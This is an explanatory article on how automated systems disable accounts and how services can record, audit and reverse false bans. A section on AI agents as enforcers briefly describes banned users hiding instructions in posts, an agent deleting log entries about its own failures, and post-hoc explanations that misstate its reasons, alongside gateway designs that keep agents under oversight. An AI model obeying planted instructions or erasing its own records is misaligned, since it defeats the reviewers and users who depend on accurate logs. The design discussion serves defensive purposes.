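# Records and Reversal of Automated Account Bans

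## How an automated system disables an account

An online service disables an account by withdrawing the user's access to it, either temporarily (a suspension) or permanently (a ban). Disablement is among the heaviest enforcement actions, the penalties a service applies under its rules, which start with a warning. On large services, software handles much of this process, from first suspecting an account to blocking its login, and it can finish before any person has looked at the account. Sometimes the software causes a false ban, the disablement of an account that had not broken the rule in question.

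### Where it happens and what the loss costs

Social platforms are the most familiar setting. An account on Instagram or Discord holds a person's messages, contacts and audience, none of which moves automatically to a new account. The Oversight Board reviews moderation at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Its 2026 decision *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* summarises comments from users who chose to write in. They reported losing business contacts as well as friends, and described damage to their mental health and finances.

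AI companies disable accounts for misuse of their models. A private user loses a chat assistant and perhaps past conversations. A business may lose more, because its software often reaches the model through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), and any product that depends on the API stops working when the account is disabled. People who aren't suspected of misuse can also lose access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sometimes puts a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity while a member's own account remains in good standing.

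Gig workers need their platform account to work, so a driver whom Uber "deactivates" immediately stops earning there. Human Rights Watch (2025), an advocacy group, found full-time platform workers in Texas whose pay was so low that a wrongful termination could push them into debt or homelessness. Its report *The Gig Trap* (2025) warns that the algorithms that discipline and fire workers can be opaque and error-prone. Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts* uses milder language, calling even a temporary loss of access "disruptive".

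Corporate security tools disable accounts to shut out an intruder rather than to punish the holder. When an employer's tool detects signs that an attacker has taken over an employee's account, it disables the account. The employee, who may have done nothing wrong, cannot open mail or files until someone restores access. In its overview of automatic attack disruption, a feature of the Defender security suite, Microsoft acknowledges that security teams might hesitate over automatic action because it can affect business operations.

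### From signal to penalty

The process starts with a signal, an event or measurement that may point to a violation. Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety* lists logins, messages and account changes as signals. Uber's signals include a selfie that must match the driver's profile photo, speed readings from the phone's sensors, and the driver's average rating from riders. Under Meta's *Disabling accounts*, users can produce a signal without writing anything, by liking or saving violating content or by belonging to a group that Meta has removed. Defender combines signals from devices, identities, email and cloud applications into one incident, then identifies which accounts the attacker controls.

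Next a program evaluates the signal. It may apply a rule, which is a condition that a person has written, or a classifier, which is a model that estimates how likely something is to belong to a category such as spam. To find known illegal images, it may compare hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, against a database. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using versions of Claude as classifiers during conversations and hash comparison to detect known child sexual abuse material. For some risks, the company also condenses many separate exchanges into summaries and analyses those, because activity such as an influence operation may look harmless when each prompt is viewed alone.

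Some services combine the methods in a rules engine. Discord built one named Osprey and gave it to ROOST, a nonprofit that maintains open-source safety tools. According to the documentation of AT Protocol, the system underneath the social network Bluesky, Osprey takes in a stream of events, applies human-written rules to them, consults classifiers or large language models if the operator has connected any, and sends out labels, verdicts and calls to other programs. Discord wanted staff to be able to put new rules into force quickly as threats emerged, so the rule that triggered a ban may have changed by the time someone investigates it.

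Scoring a post and penalizing it are separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one AI model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.93. The system does nothing if the threshold is 0.95, but may disable the user's account if it is 0.90.

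Other thresholds count violations over time. Meta adds strikes to an account for most kinds of violation and lets them expire after a year. The Oversight Board explains that the company disables accounts at scale once they reach a set number of standard strikes or a separate number of severe ones. For a single egregious violation, such as a credible threat to kill someone, Meta assesses the case individually and can ban the account whatever its strike count. Uber's ratings threshold is the minimum average for the driver's city. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on the level of violating behaviour across the customer's entire account. Under its *Usage Policy*, the company may warn a user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access.

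How often people intervene at this point depends on the service. Anthropic's older statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* described automated actions triggered by rules and thresholds, with human reviewers handling edge cases and auditing the automated systems. An Osprey operator can configure the engine to act on a language model's reports automatically or only after a person has reviewed them. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes a gradual move to more advanced AI systems, with people making the most complex and high-impact decisions. Its example concerning accounts is the final decision on an appeal against disablement, which comes after the user has lost the account.

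### The call that disables the account, and what follows

Once the penalty is decided, a program calls the function that disables the account. At its simplest, this function changes one database field from enabled to disabled. An administrator can do the same by hand in Microsoft Entra ID, a directory where companies keep their employees' accounts. In its emergency instructions, Microsoft (2026) tells administrators to clear the "Account enabled" setting and provides script commands for disabling accounts in bulk.

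One decision may require several such changes. How Defender's "Disable user" action works depends on where the account is stored. For an account on the company's own servers, it works through the domain controllers, the machines that check logins. If Entra ID holds a synchronised copy of the account, Defender disables that too. For an account that exists only in the cloud, Defender uses a special application that first checks roles and permissions. Disabling a synchronised account can therefore succeed or fail in each of two places, and somebody may later have to reverse it in both.

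Disabling an account does not necessarily log the user out. Microsoft explains that after a successful login, Entra ID gives the user's app an access token, a digital pass that lasts one hour by default. An app with a valid token may keep working for a while, and Microsoft warns that revocation may not take effect immediately. This is why the emergency instructions treat disabling the user, revoking the sessions and disabling the user's registered devices as separate steps. Alert Logic's *Configure Simple Response for Microsoft Azure Active Directory* describes a security product that automates such responses and lets customers choose to disable the account, reset its sessions, or do both.

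Further effects spread out from there, some at once and some weeks later:

- API keys stop working. A key is a long string that a customer's program sends in place of a password. Because the program never passes through the login page, the service has to revoke the key itself or check the account's status at every request.
- Linked accounts go too. Meta works to disable accounts that people create to get around its restrictions, and it may disable others that belong to the same user. Uber and other participating companies share the names of drivers deactivated for the most serious safety incidents, through the screening firm HireRight, so a finding at one company can cost a driver work at another.
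- Money stays behind. Sungat, in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, reported unused prepaid credits and an active subscription on a deactivated account, with the refund request in a separate queue from the appeal. Uber promises deactivated drivers access to the funds in their account, with exceptions for misuse of the platform, and reserves the right to make deductions.
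- Deletion timers may start. If a service erases the data of closed accounts after a fixed period, an appeal that succeeds after that date restores an empty account.
- Reports go to authorities. Under Anthropic's *CSAM detection and reporting*, a match with a known abuse image leads the company to send details of the input and the account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. Meta refers some threats of violence to the police.

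A second call can reverse some of these effects, but the service cannot take back others, such as a report to the police.

### Notice, appeal and outcome

Users learn that their account is disabled from a notice or when they fail to log in. Meta shows a message at the login screen and tells the user there whether a further review is possible. According to Uber, its drivers receive a message in the app with the reason, any earlier contact with support, an outline of the review process and a button to request a review. Under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), drivers also get an email, have 30 days to appeal and can normally expect a final answer within 14 days of the request. European Union law requires hosting services to give restricted users such an explanation, called a statement of reasons.

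Notices vary widely in how much a user can learn from them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sends an email with a link for appeals. According to OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account*, the login screen shows the same error message to people who deleted their own accounts and to people whose accounts the company deactivated, so a user who missed the email cannot tell from the screen which happened. The difference matters because OpenAI cannot reactivate a deleted account.

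A complete lockout would also prevent the user from appealing. Anthropic avoids this by letting banned users log in to a restricted screen, where they can fill out the appeal form, delete the account or export their data, although the kind of violation may limit what they can export. The Oversight Board likewise recommends that companies across the industry let people who have lost an account see the reasons for the decision and contest it.

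What happens to a disabled account depends on why the system disabled it. After a security incident, an analyst opens the affected user's entry in Defender and clicks "enable user". OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time* directs users to complete the age check to regain access. If the service alleged a violation, the user generally has to appeal, and a reversal after an appeal is called an overturn. If the appeal fails or nobody files one, the account stays closed and its data remains until the user or the service deletes it.

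### Decision record, execution history and notice

A disablement can leave behind several kinds of documentation, which people often confuse. Suppose a photo-sharing service bans an account at 03:12 one night. If its engineers have prepared well, they can find the following the next morning:

- a decision record, the stored account of why the program chose the ban: image 5519, the nudity rule, version 8 of the classifier, a score of 0.94 against a threshold of 0.90, no human review;
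- an execution history, the ordered record of what the system then did: "disable account" succeeded at 03:12:05, "end sessions" succeeded at 03:12:06, "revoke API keys" failed at 03:12:07 and succeeded on a second attempt at 03:12:40;
- a copy of the notice, which informs the user that the account broke the rules on nudity and that an appeal is possible.

The decision record and the execution history belong in an audit log, a durable store for later review. The notice sent to the user usually contains much less.

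To handle an appeal properly, a service needs the decision record, the execution history and a notice to the user. Without the decision record, an engineer can confirm that every step of the ban ran as designed but cannot tell whether image 5519 was a nude or a marble statue. Without the execution history, a reviewer can open the image, see a statue and grant the appeal, but cannot tell which steps to reverse, so the user may get the login back while the API keys stay disabled. If the service keeps both records but sends no notice, the user, who knows the picture was a statue, never learns that it was the reason for the ban. A program can also easily fill the word "nudity" into an email template while nothing stores the image or the score, and then whoever handles the appeal has only that email.

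Existing tools also keep such information in separate places. When Defender disables an account on a company's own servers, it acts by default through LocalSystem, a built-in Windows identity, on the domain controller. Microsoft provides a search query for these events, but the results mix automatic disablements with those an analyst triggered by hand. An investigator can learn from them that a server disabled the user, and when. To find out why, the investigator has to open the incident page, where Defender displays the full details of the attack, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*.

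Restoring a wrongly disabled account requires both documentation and a reversal path, meaning the saved data, authority and procedure someone needs to undo the disablement. If the photo service had erased the user's pictures along with the login, its staff could have proved the mistake from the audit log but would have had nothing to return. Any service that automates bans must therefore have both in place after it disables an account, so that someone can find a mistake and correct it.

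## What a record of each action must contain

Once somebody finds a false ban, staff have to work out what caused it, because the cause determines which other accounts they should check. An appeal may alert them to one wrongly closed account, but they cannot tell from the appeal alone whether the program misread a photograph, applied a faulty rule or disabled the wrong person's account. They need to restore only one account if the program misread a photograph, but may need to restore thousands if the rule was faulty, including many whose owners never appealed.

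### The case for audit trails

The law professor Danielle Keats Citron made this argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008), an article about American agencies that used computers to make welfare decisions. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of how they had judged each eligibility criterion, so caseworkers could not check individual decisions for errors. Colorado's system also could not list the people it had found ineligible or whose benefits it had ended, so anyone who discovered a faulty rule had no direct way to find the people the rule had harmed.

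Citron gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman on food stamps who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can raise her allotment, but the computer system does not. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with the sister, or the programmers may have written a rule that wrongly excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives. The system also made caseworkers enter whether a person was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy called for, and that answer may have changed the result. The woman gets the same refusal in every case, and without a record nobody can tell whether the mistake was in the facts entered about her or in the rule.

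Citron's remedy is an audit trail that records the facts of the case, the rule applied in each "mini-decision", and the identity of whoever entered the facts. She expects it to cost money to build but little to run. She also suggests that it might make hearing officers less inclined to presume that the computer is right. This last point is a prediction, whereas Colorado's state auditor had documented the missing case histories. Twelve years later, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) also attributed the difficulty of challenging automated benefit decisions to the lack of audit trails from which anyone could recover the grounds for them.

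Citron's legal argument rests on the American Constitution's guarantee of due process, which binds governments but not a private photo-sharing service. The practical argument applies to both, and Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) extend it to companies in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They borrow from English administrative law, under which courts generally ask whether a public body followed a proper process rather than whether it reached the right result. They call a decision "reviewable" if the organisation has kept suitable records at every stage, from commissioning the system to dealing with the consequences of its decisions.

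Much research on accountability tries to explain how a model reached its output. Cobbe and her co-authors think this is too narrow, because problems often start outside the model, in the purpose it serves or the assumptions of the people who deploy it. For example, a manager might set the ban threshold too low for a spam classifier that performs exactly as its developers measured, and explaining the classifier would not reveal the mistake. Cobbe and her co-authors therefore want records of inputs, outputs, versions, times and exceptional events, as well as the steps taken to carry out each decision and how the organisation communicated it. They insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure.

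They also warn against recording everything, which can overwhelm a reviewer and expose the people described in the records. A service therefore needs a reason for each field it keeps.

### The fields, filled in for one account

Suppose a social network releases version 41 of a rule against link spam at 09:00. Version 40 disabled an account when a classifier scored its posts at 0.95 or higher, and version 41 lowers that threshold to 0.90. By the time an engineer withdraws version 41 at 15:00, it has disabled 12,000 accounts. One of them, account 80317, belongs to a volunteer who had posted the same flood-warning link in 24 neighbourhood groups.

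| Field | Question it answers | Entry for account 80317 |
|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | Which entries belong together? | A-5523 |
| Account | Who lost access? | 80317 |
| Evidence | What did the program examine? | Posts 601 to 624 as they stood at 11:42:05, with the location and hash of each saved copy |
| Rule version | Which condition did the account meet? | Link spam, version 41 |
| Model version | Which model produced the score? | Link classifier, version 12 |
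| Score and threshold | How close was the case? | 0.91 against 0.90 |
| Authority | Who or what allowed the action? | Rules engine, under the duty manager's approval of version 41 at 08:50; no human review of this account |
| Prior state | What would a restoration have to bring back? | Enabled; direct messages limited until 1 June after a warning; API key K1 active; key K2 already revoked at the user's request |
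| Steps and results | What did the system do, and did it work? | Login disabled 11:42:08; sessions ended 11:42:09; revocation of K1 timed out 11:42:14, succeeded 11:42:20 |
| Notice | What did the user learn, and when? | Spam notice, template 7, emailed 11:42:25 |
| Expiry | When does the action end by itself? | Never; the ban is permanent |
| Reversal | Has anyone undone it? | No reversal recorded |

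The evidence field can hold the material itself or a pointer to it. A pointer takes less space and keeps private content out of the log, but the original evidence is lost if the user edits the post or the service deletes it along with the account. The network in the example therefore saves a copy elsewhere and puts the copy's location and hash in the record. A reviewer can later hash the copy and confirm that the result matches the hash in the record.

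The record of a ban should include the posts themselves, not just a label such as "repeated spam". *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented insurance case in which software finds three exceptions to the company's guidelines. An AI system condenses them into "one material issue", and a junior employee approves the policy based on that summary. If the company keeps only the summary, nobody can compare it with the facts. Bhadane and colleagues want the system to store a "decision read set", which contains every input the decision used, with its value at the time and its version. These inputs include thresholds, earlier decisions, deadlines and the rules on who has authority.

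Each record must include the version of the rule, because a policy and the code that applies it can differ. Colorado's programmers changed more than nine hundred rules while encoding them, according to Citron. Recording "version 41" identifies the code that ran and makes it possible to find all 12,000 accounts by searching for that version. Recording only "link spam policy" would not be enough, because the policy document was the same before and after 09:00.

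With the score and threshold, staff can narrow that search. An account that scored 0.97 would have lost access under version 40 as well. One that scored 0.91 lost it only because someone moved the threshold, so it makes sense to review accounts like it first when deciding which bans to reverse. If the record held only the word "spam", staff would have to re-examine all 12,000 accounts.

The authority field is easy to fill in badly. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window before one email went to a press address, but the server that issues permissions has none covering that email, so the firm's claim fails. In the network's case, the duty manager's approval should be an entry in the system that grants approvals, and it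 should define what the rule may do. If the manager had approved a trial on 500 accounts, the next 11,500 bans were unauthorized, even though they ran without a technical fault.

Without the prior state, whoever reverses the ban has to guess which settings to restore. Switching everything on would lift the limit on direct messages, which came from an earlier warning unrelated to the flood link. It would also reactivate key K2, which the user had asked the network to revoke, perhaps because it had leaked. The program has to record the prior state before it changes anything, since the old values may be gone a second later.

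The notice field should identify the text the user was sent, because templates change. The expiry field matters most for suspensions, because software can't reopen an account on time if the end date appears only in an email to the user. The record of a reversal needs a link to the action it undoes, so that a reviewer who opens either entry can find the other.

Sometimes a field is empty when a reviewer needs it. In another of Zhao's cases, the permission server's log for one hour was lost in a storage migration, and an email from that hour has no recorded permission. Zhao rules the case "undecidable" and requires the auditor to name the missing record. A service that cannot find the evidence behind a ban is in the same position. Its staff can truthfully tell the user that they cannot confirm the violation, but a surviving score of 0.91 does not justify treating the ban as correct.

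### One entry before the action, another after it

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an "action audit trail" for AI systems. The software writes an entry before each action, another afterwards, and an error entry if the action fails. Each entry links to the request that triggered the action. A single entry written afterwards could hold all the same fields, but it would never be written if the program crashed during the action.

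To disable login for account 80317, the program writes "about to disable login, action A-5523" in the log, calls the account database, receives confirmation and writes "login disabled". If the machine running the program loses power after the database disables the account but before the program writes the final entry, a log that holds only completed actions will have no record of the change. The volunteer will be unable to log in, and the support team will find no ban to review. The earlier entry lets a recovery program find A-5523 by searching for actions that have a beginning but no result.

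The log alone isn't enough to tell how far the program got. If the power had failed a moment earlier, before the call, the log would contain the same single entry, but the volunteer would still have access. The recovery program therefore has to check the account in the database. If the account was disabled by action A-5523, the program records the step as complete and notes that it determined this after a crash. If the account is still enabled, the program can retry the call or cancel the action. The log needs both the earlier and the later entries, because with only the earlier ones nobody could tell which bans took effect and which failed.

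The program must wait until the log has safely stored the first entry before it calls the database, or a crash could still erase the only record of the action. When the log is down, the network must either stop banning accounts, which lets spam continue until the log recovers, or create bans that nobody can explain. For ordinary spam, holding the bans in a queue seems less harmful. A security tool that is shutting an intruder out of an employee's account has a stronger case for acting at once, provided it writes to a local backup log.

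Retries can also repeat an action that has already succeeded. When the program tried to revoke key K1 at 11:42:09, it received no reply within five seconds. The key service may never have received the request, or it may have revoked the key and the reply was lost. The program cannot tell which, so it sends the request again, and it needs a way to do this without revoking the key twice.

An idempotency key solves this. It is a unique label for the intended step, here perhaps "A-5523/revoke-K1". The program creates the label once and sends it with every attempt, because the receiving service would treat a new label as a new step. When the service performs the step, it stores the label with the result. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result without repeating the step. It must save the label and make the change in a single database transaction,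 so that a crash cannot leave one without the other.

Disabling an account that is already disabled can still do harm. The repeated action could add a second strike, send a second notice or pay a refund twice. It could also damage the record. If the program captures the prior state again on its second attempt, it saves "disabled" as the state to restore. A late retry is worse because it can undo a successful appeal. If a repeated request to disable the login sits in a queue for two days while the volunteer appeals and wins, a service that recognises the request's label will ignore it when it arrives, but a service without labels will ban the volunteer again.

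The label prevents an action from being repeated, but it doesn't stop an action that has never run and is no longer justified, such as a ban still queued at 15:00 when the engineer withdraws version 41. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent that may approve insurance payouts below $5,000 approves one for $4,800, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out. Their controller marks the earlier approval as stale and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. Immediately before each action, including retries, it checks again that the approval still holds. A ban queue needs the same check, because the entry written beforehand shows only that the program intended the ban at 11:42, not that it may still carry it out at 15:05.

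### Protecting the entries from later changes

Programs can add entries to an append-only log but cannot change or remove them. When the network restores account 80317, its staff leave the ban's entry as it is and add a new one, "A-9108 reverses A-5523". A later reader can then see that the ban happened and that someone reversed it. In the table, "no reversal recorded" is the result of a search run that morning, and no one updates the field later.

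Ordinary access settings can enforce this rule, but an administrator who controls the settings can lift it. Hash chaining makes such a change detectable. In practice, nobody can find two texts to which a good hash function, H, gives the same fingerprint. Each entry r_i gets a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)`

The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. Here are three entries for the volunteer's ban, with invented hashes cut to four characters (the common function SHA-256 produces 64):

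| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| r_1 | A-5523: about to disable 80317, score 0.91 | h_1 = H(h_0, r_1) = 4c1e |
| r_2 | A-5523: login disabled | h_2 = H(4c1e, r_2) = a907 |
| r_3 | A-5523: notice sent | h_3 = H(a907, r_3) = 52bd |

Suppose an employee later changes 0.91 to 0.97 to make the ban look better justified. Anyone who recomputes the first hash gets, say, e83b, which doesn't match the stored 4c1e. If the employee replaces the stored hash too, the second entry's hash no longer matches, because a907 depended on 4c1e. To hide the change, the employee must recompute every hash from the altered entry to the end of the log.

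Someone with full control of the log can do that. The resulting chain is consistent but ends in a different value, which only someone who kept 52bd elsewhere can notice. Deleting from the end is easier, because the two entries left after removing r_3 already form a valid chain ending in a907. *BioFirewall* (2026), which presents a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges both weaknesses in its own log. Its release detects accidental damage and tampering by people without special privileges, but not a rewrite by whoever administers the log. Computing the hashes with a secret key would also expose an intruder who can write to the log but does not have the key. To catch the administrator, a second party has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries.

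*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that outsiders may still have to trust the operator of a tamper-evident log. It proposes publishing hashes to a blockchain, but accepts that a trusted timestamping service or a public transparency log could also work, under different assumptions. For convincing outsiders, the choice of technology matters less than who controls it and how often the service sends a hash. If the network sends a hash every hour, its administrator can still rewrite anything logged since the last one, which on the morning of version 41 would mean about 2,000 bans.

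Even a perfectly protected chain proves only that the entries have not changed since the outside party received the hash. If a faulty program writes 0.97 when the classifier returned 0.91, the chain preserves 0.97, and it cannot preserve an entry the program never wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for AI agents with encrypted entries and blockchain anchoring, lists completeness as a "non-goal". It protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that all of them do. Chaining would not have helped the Colorado caseworkers, because their system had no case histories.

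To find missing entries in the audit log, the network needs a second record that the banning program doesn't write. Zhao recommends comparing the two in both directions, drawing on financial auditing, which distinguishes checking that recorded events happened from checking that all events were recorded. The account database can supply the second record if it keeps its own log of changes. If the database disabled an account and the audit log has no matching entry, an entry is missing. An audit entry with no matching database change means that the action failed or the entry is false. Neither comparison catches a wrong score in an audit entry, because the database never held the score. The network would have to check scores against the classifier's own output log.

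### When an AI agent enforces the rules

A service may give some of this work to an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses the steps and calls other programs to carry them out. It might read reported posts, look up the account's history and call the function that disables the account. Under the principle of auditability, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify the agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. The agent's developers must build logging that captures inputs, each call with its parameters and result, and the agent's stated reasoning, including plans it rejected. The company that deploys the agent must protect those logs and set up alerts. If several agents share the work, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep their records consistent.

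The agent should not have write access to the log. An enforcement agent reads text by people who may want to avoid a ban, and some of them will hide instructions in their posts. If the agent follows one of these instructions and can edit the log, it can remove the evidence as well as spare the account. Even without bad intent, an agent asked to clean up after a failed task might delete the entries that described the failure. And if the agent writes the only account of what it did, a reviewer has nothing to check that account against.

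*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes one way to separate them. The agent sends each request to a gateway, a program on another machine for which the agent holds no credentials. The gateway decides whether to allow the request and records its decision in a hash-chained log before anything happens. Kodathala acknowledges that an agent with other tools for doing the same thing can bypass the gateway and leave no entry in the log. Bhadane and colleagues close this gap by giving the credentials for consequential actions to a separate connector, which must obtain a current permission before each call. For bans, this means the agent can propose disabling account 80317 but has no password to do it. A database administrator can still edit the account by hand without creating a log entry, so the network also needs the comparison with the database's own records.

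A company must store the original decision, because it cannot recover it by asking the model again when a user appeals. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and by the time of the appeal the company may have replaced the model or changed its instructions, and the posts may be gone. Even if the model again concludes that the account was spam, this shows only how it judges the case today. If staff ask it why it banned the account last month, it writes a new explanation, which may be convincing even if the reasons it gives played no part in the ban.

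Bhadane and colleagues therefore reconstruct a past decision entirely from recorded events, without calling a model again. Their design stores the model's output as another input, alongside the threshold and the rule that turned it into an action. Rerunning the rule on the stored values gives the same result every time, so a reviewer can check whether the software followed the rule. This check does not show whether the model's judgement was sound. A fresh run of the model may help assess that as a second opinion, but it is a new decision and needs its own record.

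The same caution applies to the reasoning that an agent writes down as it works. This reasoning is worth keeping because it can show, for example, that the agent mistook a flood warning for an advertisement. But it is the agent's description of its own decision, so a reviewer should compare it with the posts.

### The privacy objection

A detailed log is also dangerous to keep, because it can hold private messages, photographs, location data and false accusations. In the example, it would link 12,000 people to spam, including a volunteer who had warned the neighbours about a flood. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that records kept for review can reveal personal matters if they leak, and may attract law enforcement agencies or surveillance programmes. Data protection law generally forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and in some circumstances gives people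 a right to have it erased. An append-only log seems to conflict with these rules because it never deletes anything.

The network can remove much of the conflict by keeping the posts in a separate, encrypted evidence store and putting only their hashes in the chain. To erase the posts, it deletes them or destroys their decryption key, and the chain still verifies because the hashes remain. Kodathala's gateway similarly clears encrypted content but leaves the log's rows in place. A plain hash can still reveal content that is easy to guess. For example, anyone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match. The network should therefore mix a secret random value into each hash and destroy that value along with the content.

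The network can pseudonymize the entries that stay in the log by replacing each account number with a random code and storing the table that links codes to accounts elsewhere. An analyst can then count the bans under version 41 without learning who was banned. The protection is partial, because staff who handle appeals need the table, and the log still concerns identifiable people for as long as the table exists. Deleting a person's row from the table removes the link, but the network can then no longer restore that person's account.

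Access also needs limits. An engineer investigating a faulty threshold needs versions and scores, not the volunteer's posts, while a reviewer handling the volunteer's appeal needs only that volunteer's posts. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the operator disclose them one event at a time. Cobbe and colleagues also recommend that organisations record who consulted audit data, and how, when and why. This adds another small log about people, but without it nobody could tell whether an employee had been browsing the evidence store.

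Deciding how long to keep records is the hardest part, because deleting them destroys the means of correcting mistakes. To limit the loss, the network might keep the posts for six months, the decision fields for two years and anonymous counts indefinitely. The posts should outlast the period for appeals. Uber gives its Colorado drivers 30 days to file an appeal, so evidence deleted after two weeks would be gone before some of them had started. If an engineer discovers the fault in version 41 only after a year, the posts will have been deleted and nobody can judge each case again. But the network can still use the decision fields to find every account that scored between 0.90 and 0.95, and reverse those bans because the threshold was wrong.

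That would not work for every error. If the classifier had mistaken flood warnings for advertisements at a score of 0.98, the versions and numbers would look normal, and a reviewer could find the mistake only by reading the posts. A service that deletes evidence early will never find some of its false bans. It should at least keep the prior state for as long as it is willing to reverse a ban, because that field is needed to restore the account and contains little sensitive information.

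## What it takes to undo a disablement

The network's staff can see what the ban changed on account 80317 in the record of action A-5523, but they still have to reverse those changes themselves. A support worker may learn that key K1 was active at 11:42 but lack permission to reactivate it, and an engineer with permission may find that the key service has already destroyed it. Some effects can't be reversed even if every setting is restored, such as a neighbour having missed the flood warning.

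### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classify the actions of AI agents by how far anyone can undo them, and set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the prior state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Whoever reverses the action must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And the changed state must not have been seen, received or acted on by anyone outside. They point out that an audit log may meet the first condition but not the other two.

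Because of the condition about authority, the same ban can be reversible for a senior reviewer and irreversible for the support worker who answers the user's email. Services have a reason to restrict this authority, since a worker who can reopen any account could be bribed to do it. But if an engineer has to find an absent manager before lifting a ban that everyone agrees was wrong, the user waits for no good reason. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission to act under some condition should also cover the reversal if that condition later becomes false. The duty manager's approval of version 41 at 08:50 would then have let the engineer undo its bans at 15:00 without asking again. Rollback is the part of the paper's design that goes furthest beyond what current software can do.

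The condition about outsiders is the hardest for a ban to meet, because friends notice that a profile has gone and passengers ride with another driver. If an engineer reverses a ban within seconds, in the middle of the night, perhaps nobody will notice. In most other cases, some effects remain after the reversal, and the service has to decide what else to do about them.

Waghmare and Sufi call an action "compensable" if a known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent state at a limited cost. Under their definition, the state must be acceptable to the party whose authority is in question, which for a ban is the service. The person who lost the account may judge the result differently. A platform could decide that an apology and a working login are equivalent to what a driver had before, even if the driver is now two weeks behind on rent.

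### Compensating actions

A compensating action is a step that offsets an effect nobody can undo exactly. The idea comes from database research. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all, and while one runs, the database usually locks the records involved, so other users have to wait. For work that takes hours, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a series of short transactions, which they named a saga. Each short transaction T_i has a compensating transaction C_i, and the system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

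`T_1, T_2, ..., T_n`

`T_1, T_2, ..., T_j, C_j, ..., C_2, C_1`

Either every step succeeds, or the work stops after step j and the system offsets the completed steps, starting with the latest.

In their example, a flight has 50 reservations when a customer books a seat, bringing the total to 51. Three other people then book, bringing it to 54. If the first customer's booking falls through, the compensating transaction can't reset the total to 50, because that would erase the three later reservations. It has to subtract one, leaving 53. The database never returns to its earlier state, but that booking no longer counts.

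Garcia-Molina and Salem had in mind work that stops partway, as when the key service crashes after a ban has disabled the login. A false ban has usually completed every step by the time anyone complains. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) consider transactions like this, which looked correct to the system when it completed them but turn out to be mistaken because of facts discovered later. Their method removes the effects of the mistake and leaves later work in place, even work that relied on the mistaken result. They accept that the database may then differ from what it would have held if the mistake had never happened.

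When a customer returns goods, a shop can refund the price or give credit. It must also decide whether to cancel the replacement stock it has ordered and whether to keep the customer on its mailing list. These decisions depend on the shop's policy, so they cannot be read from the database. A service that lifts a ban has similar choices to make about strikes, linked accounts and unused subscription time, and it is better to settle them before the first appeal arrives.

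Compensations can fail too. If the code for one contains a bug, running it again will probably hit the same bug, and the system can neither finish the work nor undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping an alternative version written in a different way, or having a programmer repair the step by hand. They also warn that the code for each compensation must be kept for as long as anyone may need it, which for a ban could be years. If the network replaces its key service in that time, the old reversal code will stop working, and somebody will have to write a new procedure for keys that the old service revoked.

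Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues observe that many developers can write and test a saga, but few can make it handle a server crash correctly. They recommend durable execution, in which software saves a workflow's progress so it can resume after a failure, but say this alone is not enough. According to Korth and colleagues, a system that has decided to compensate must complete the compensation. Someone should therefore keep track of a half-restored account, with a working login but API keys that still don't work, until the remaining steps succeed.

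*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes requiring every AI agent tool with a reversible effect to expose a compensating action, and requiring the agent's manifest, a file describing what the agent can do, to name that action. A tool for disabling accounts would come with one for enabling them. A program could then call the reversal directly, without anyone having to file a ticket and wait for a colleague to handle it.

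To reverse an action, an agent needs to know both which operation to use and the right inputs for it, such as the identifier of the key to reactivate, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out. If developers merely instruct an agent to recover from a failure, it has to infer those inputs from its context and the tools' descriptions. *POLAR* (2026) objects that existing saga systems for agents derive the undo sequence from the steps already taken, so people can check it only afterwards. A service can avoid both problems by writing the reversal of a ban alongside the ban itself and trying it on test accounts before a new rule goes live. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise calls for a tested recovery procedure instead of an informal instruction to restore the old version.

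### The effects of a ban, one by one

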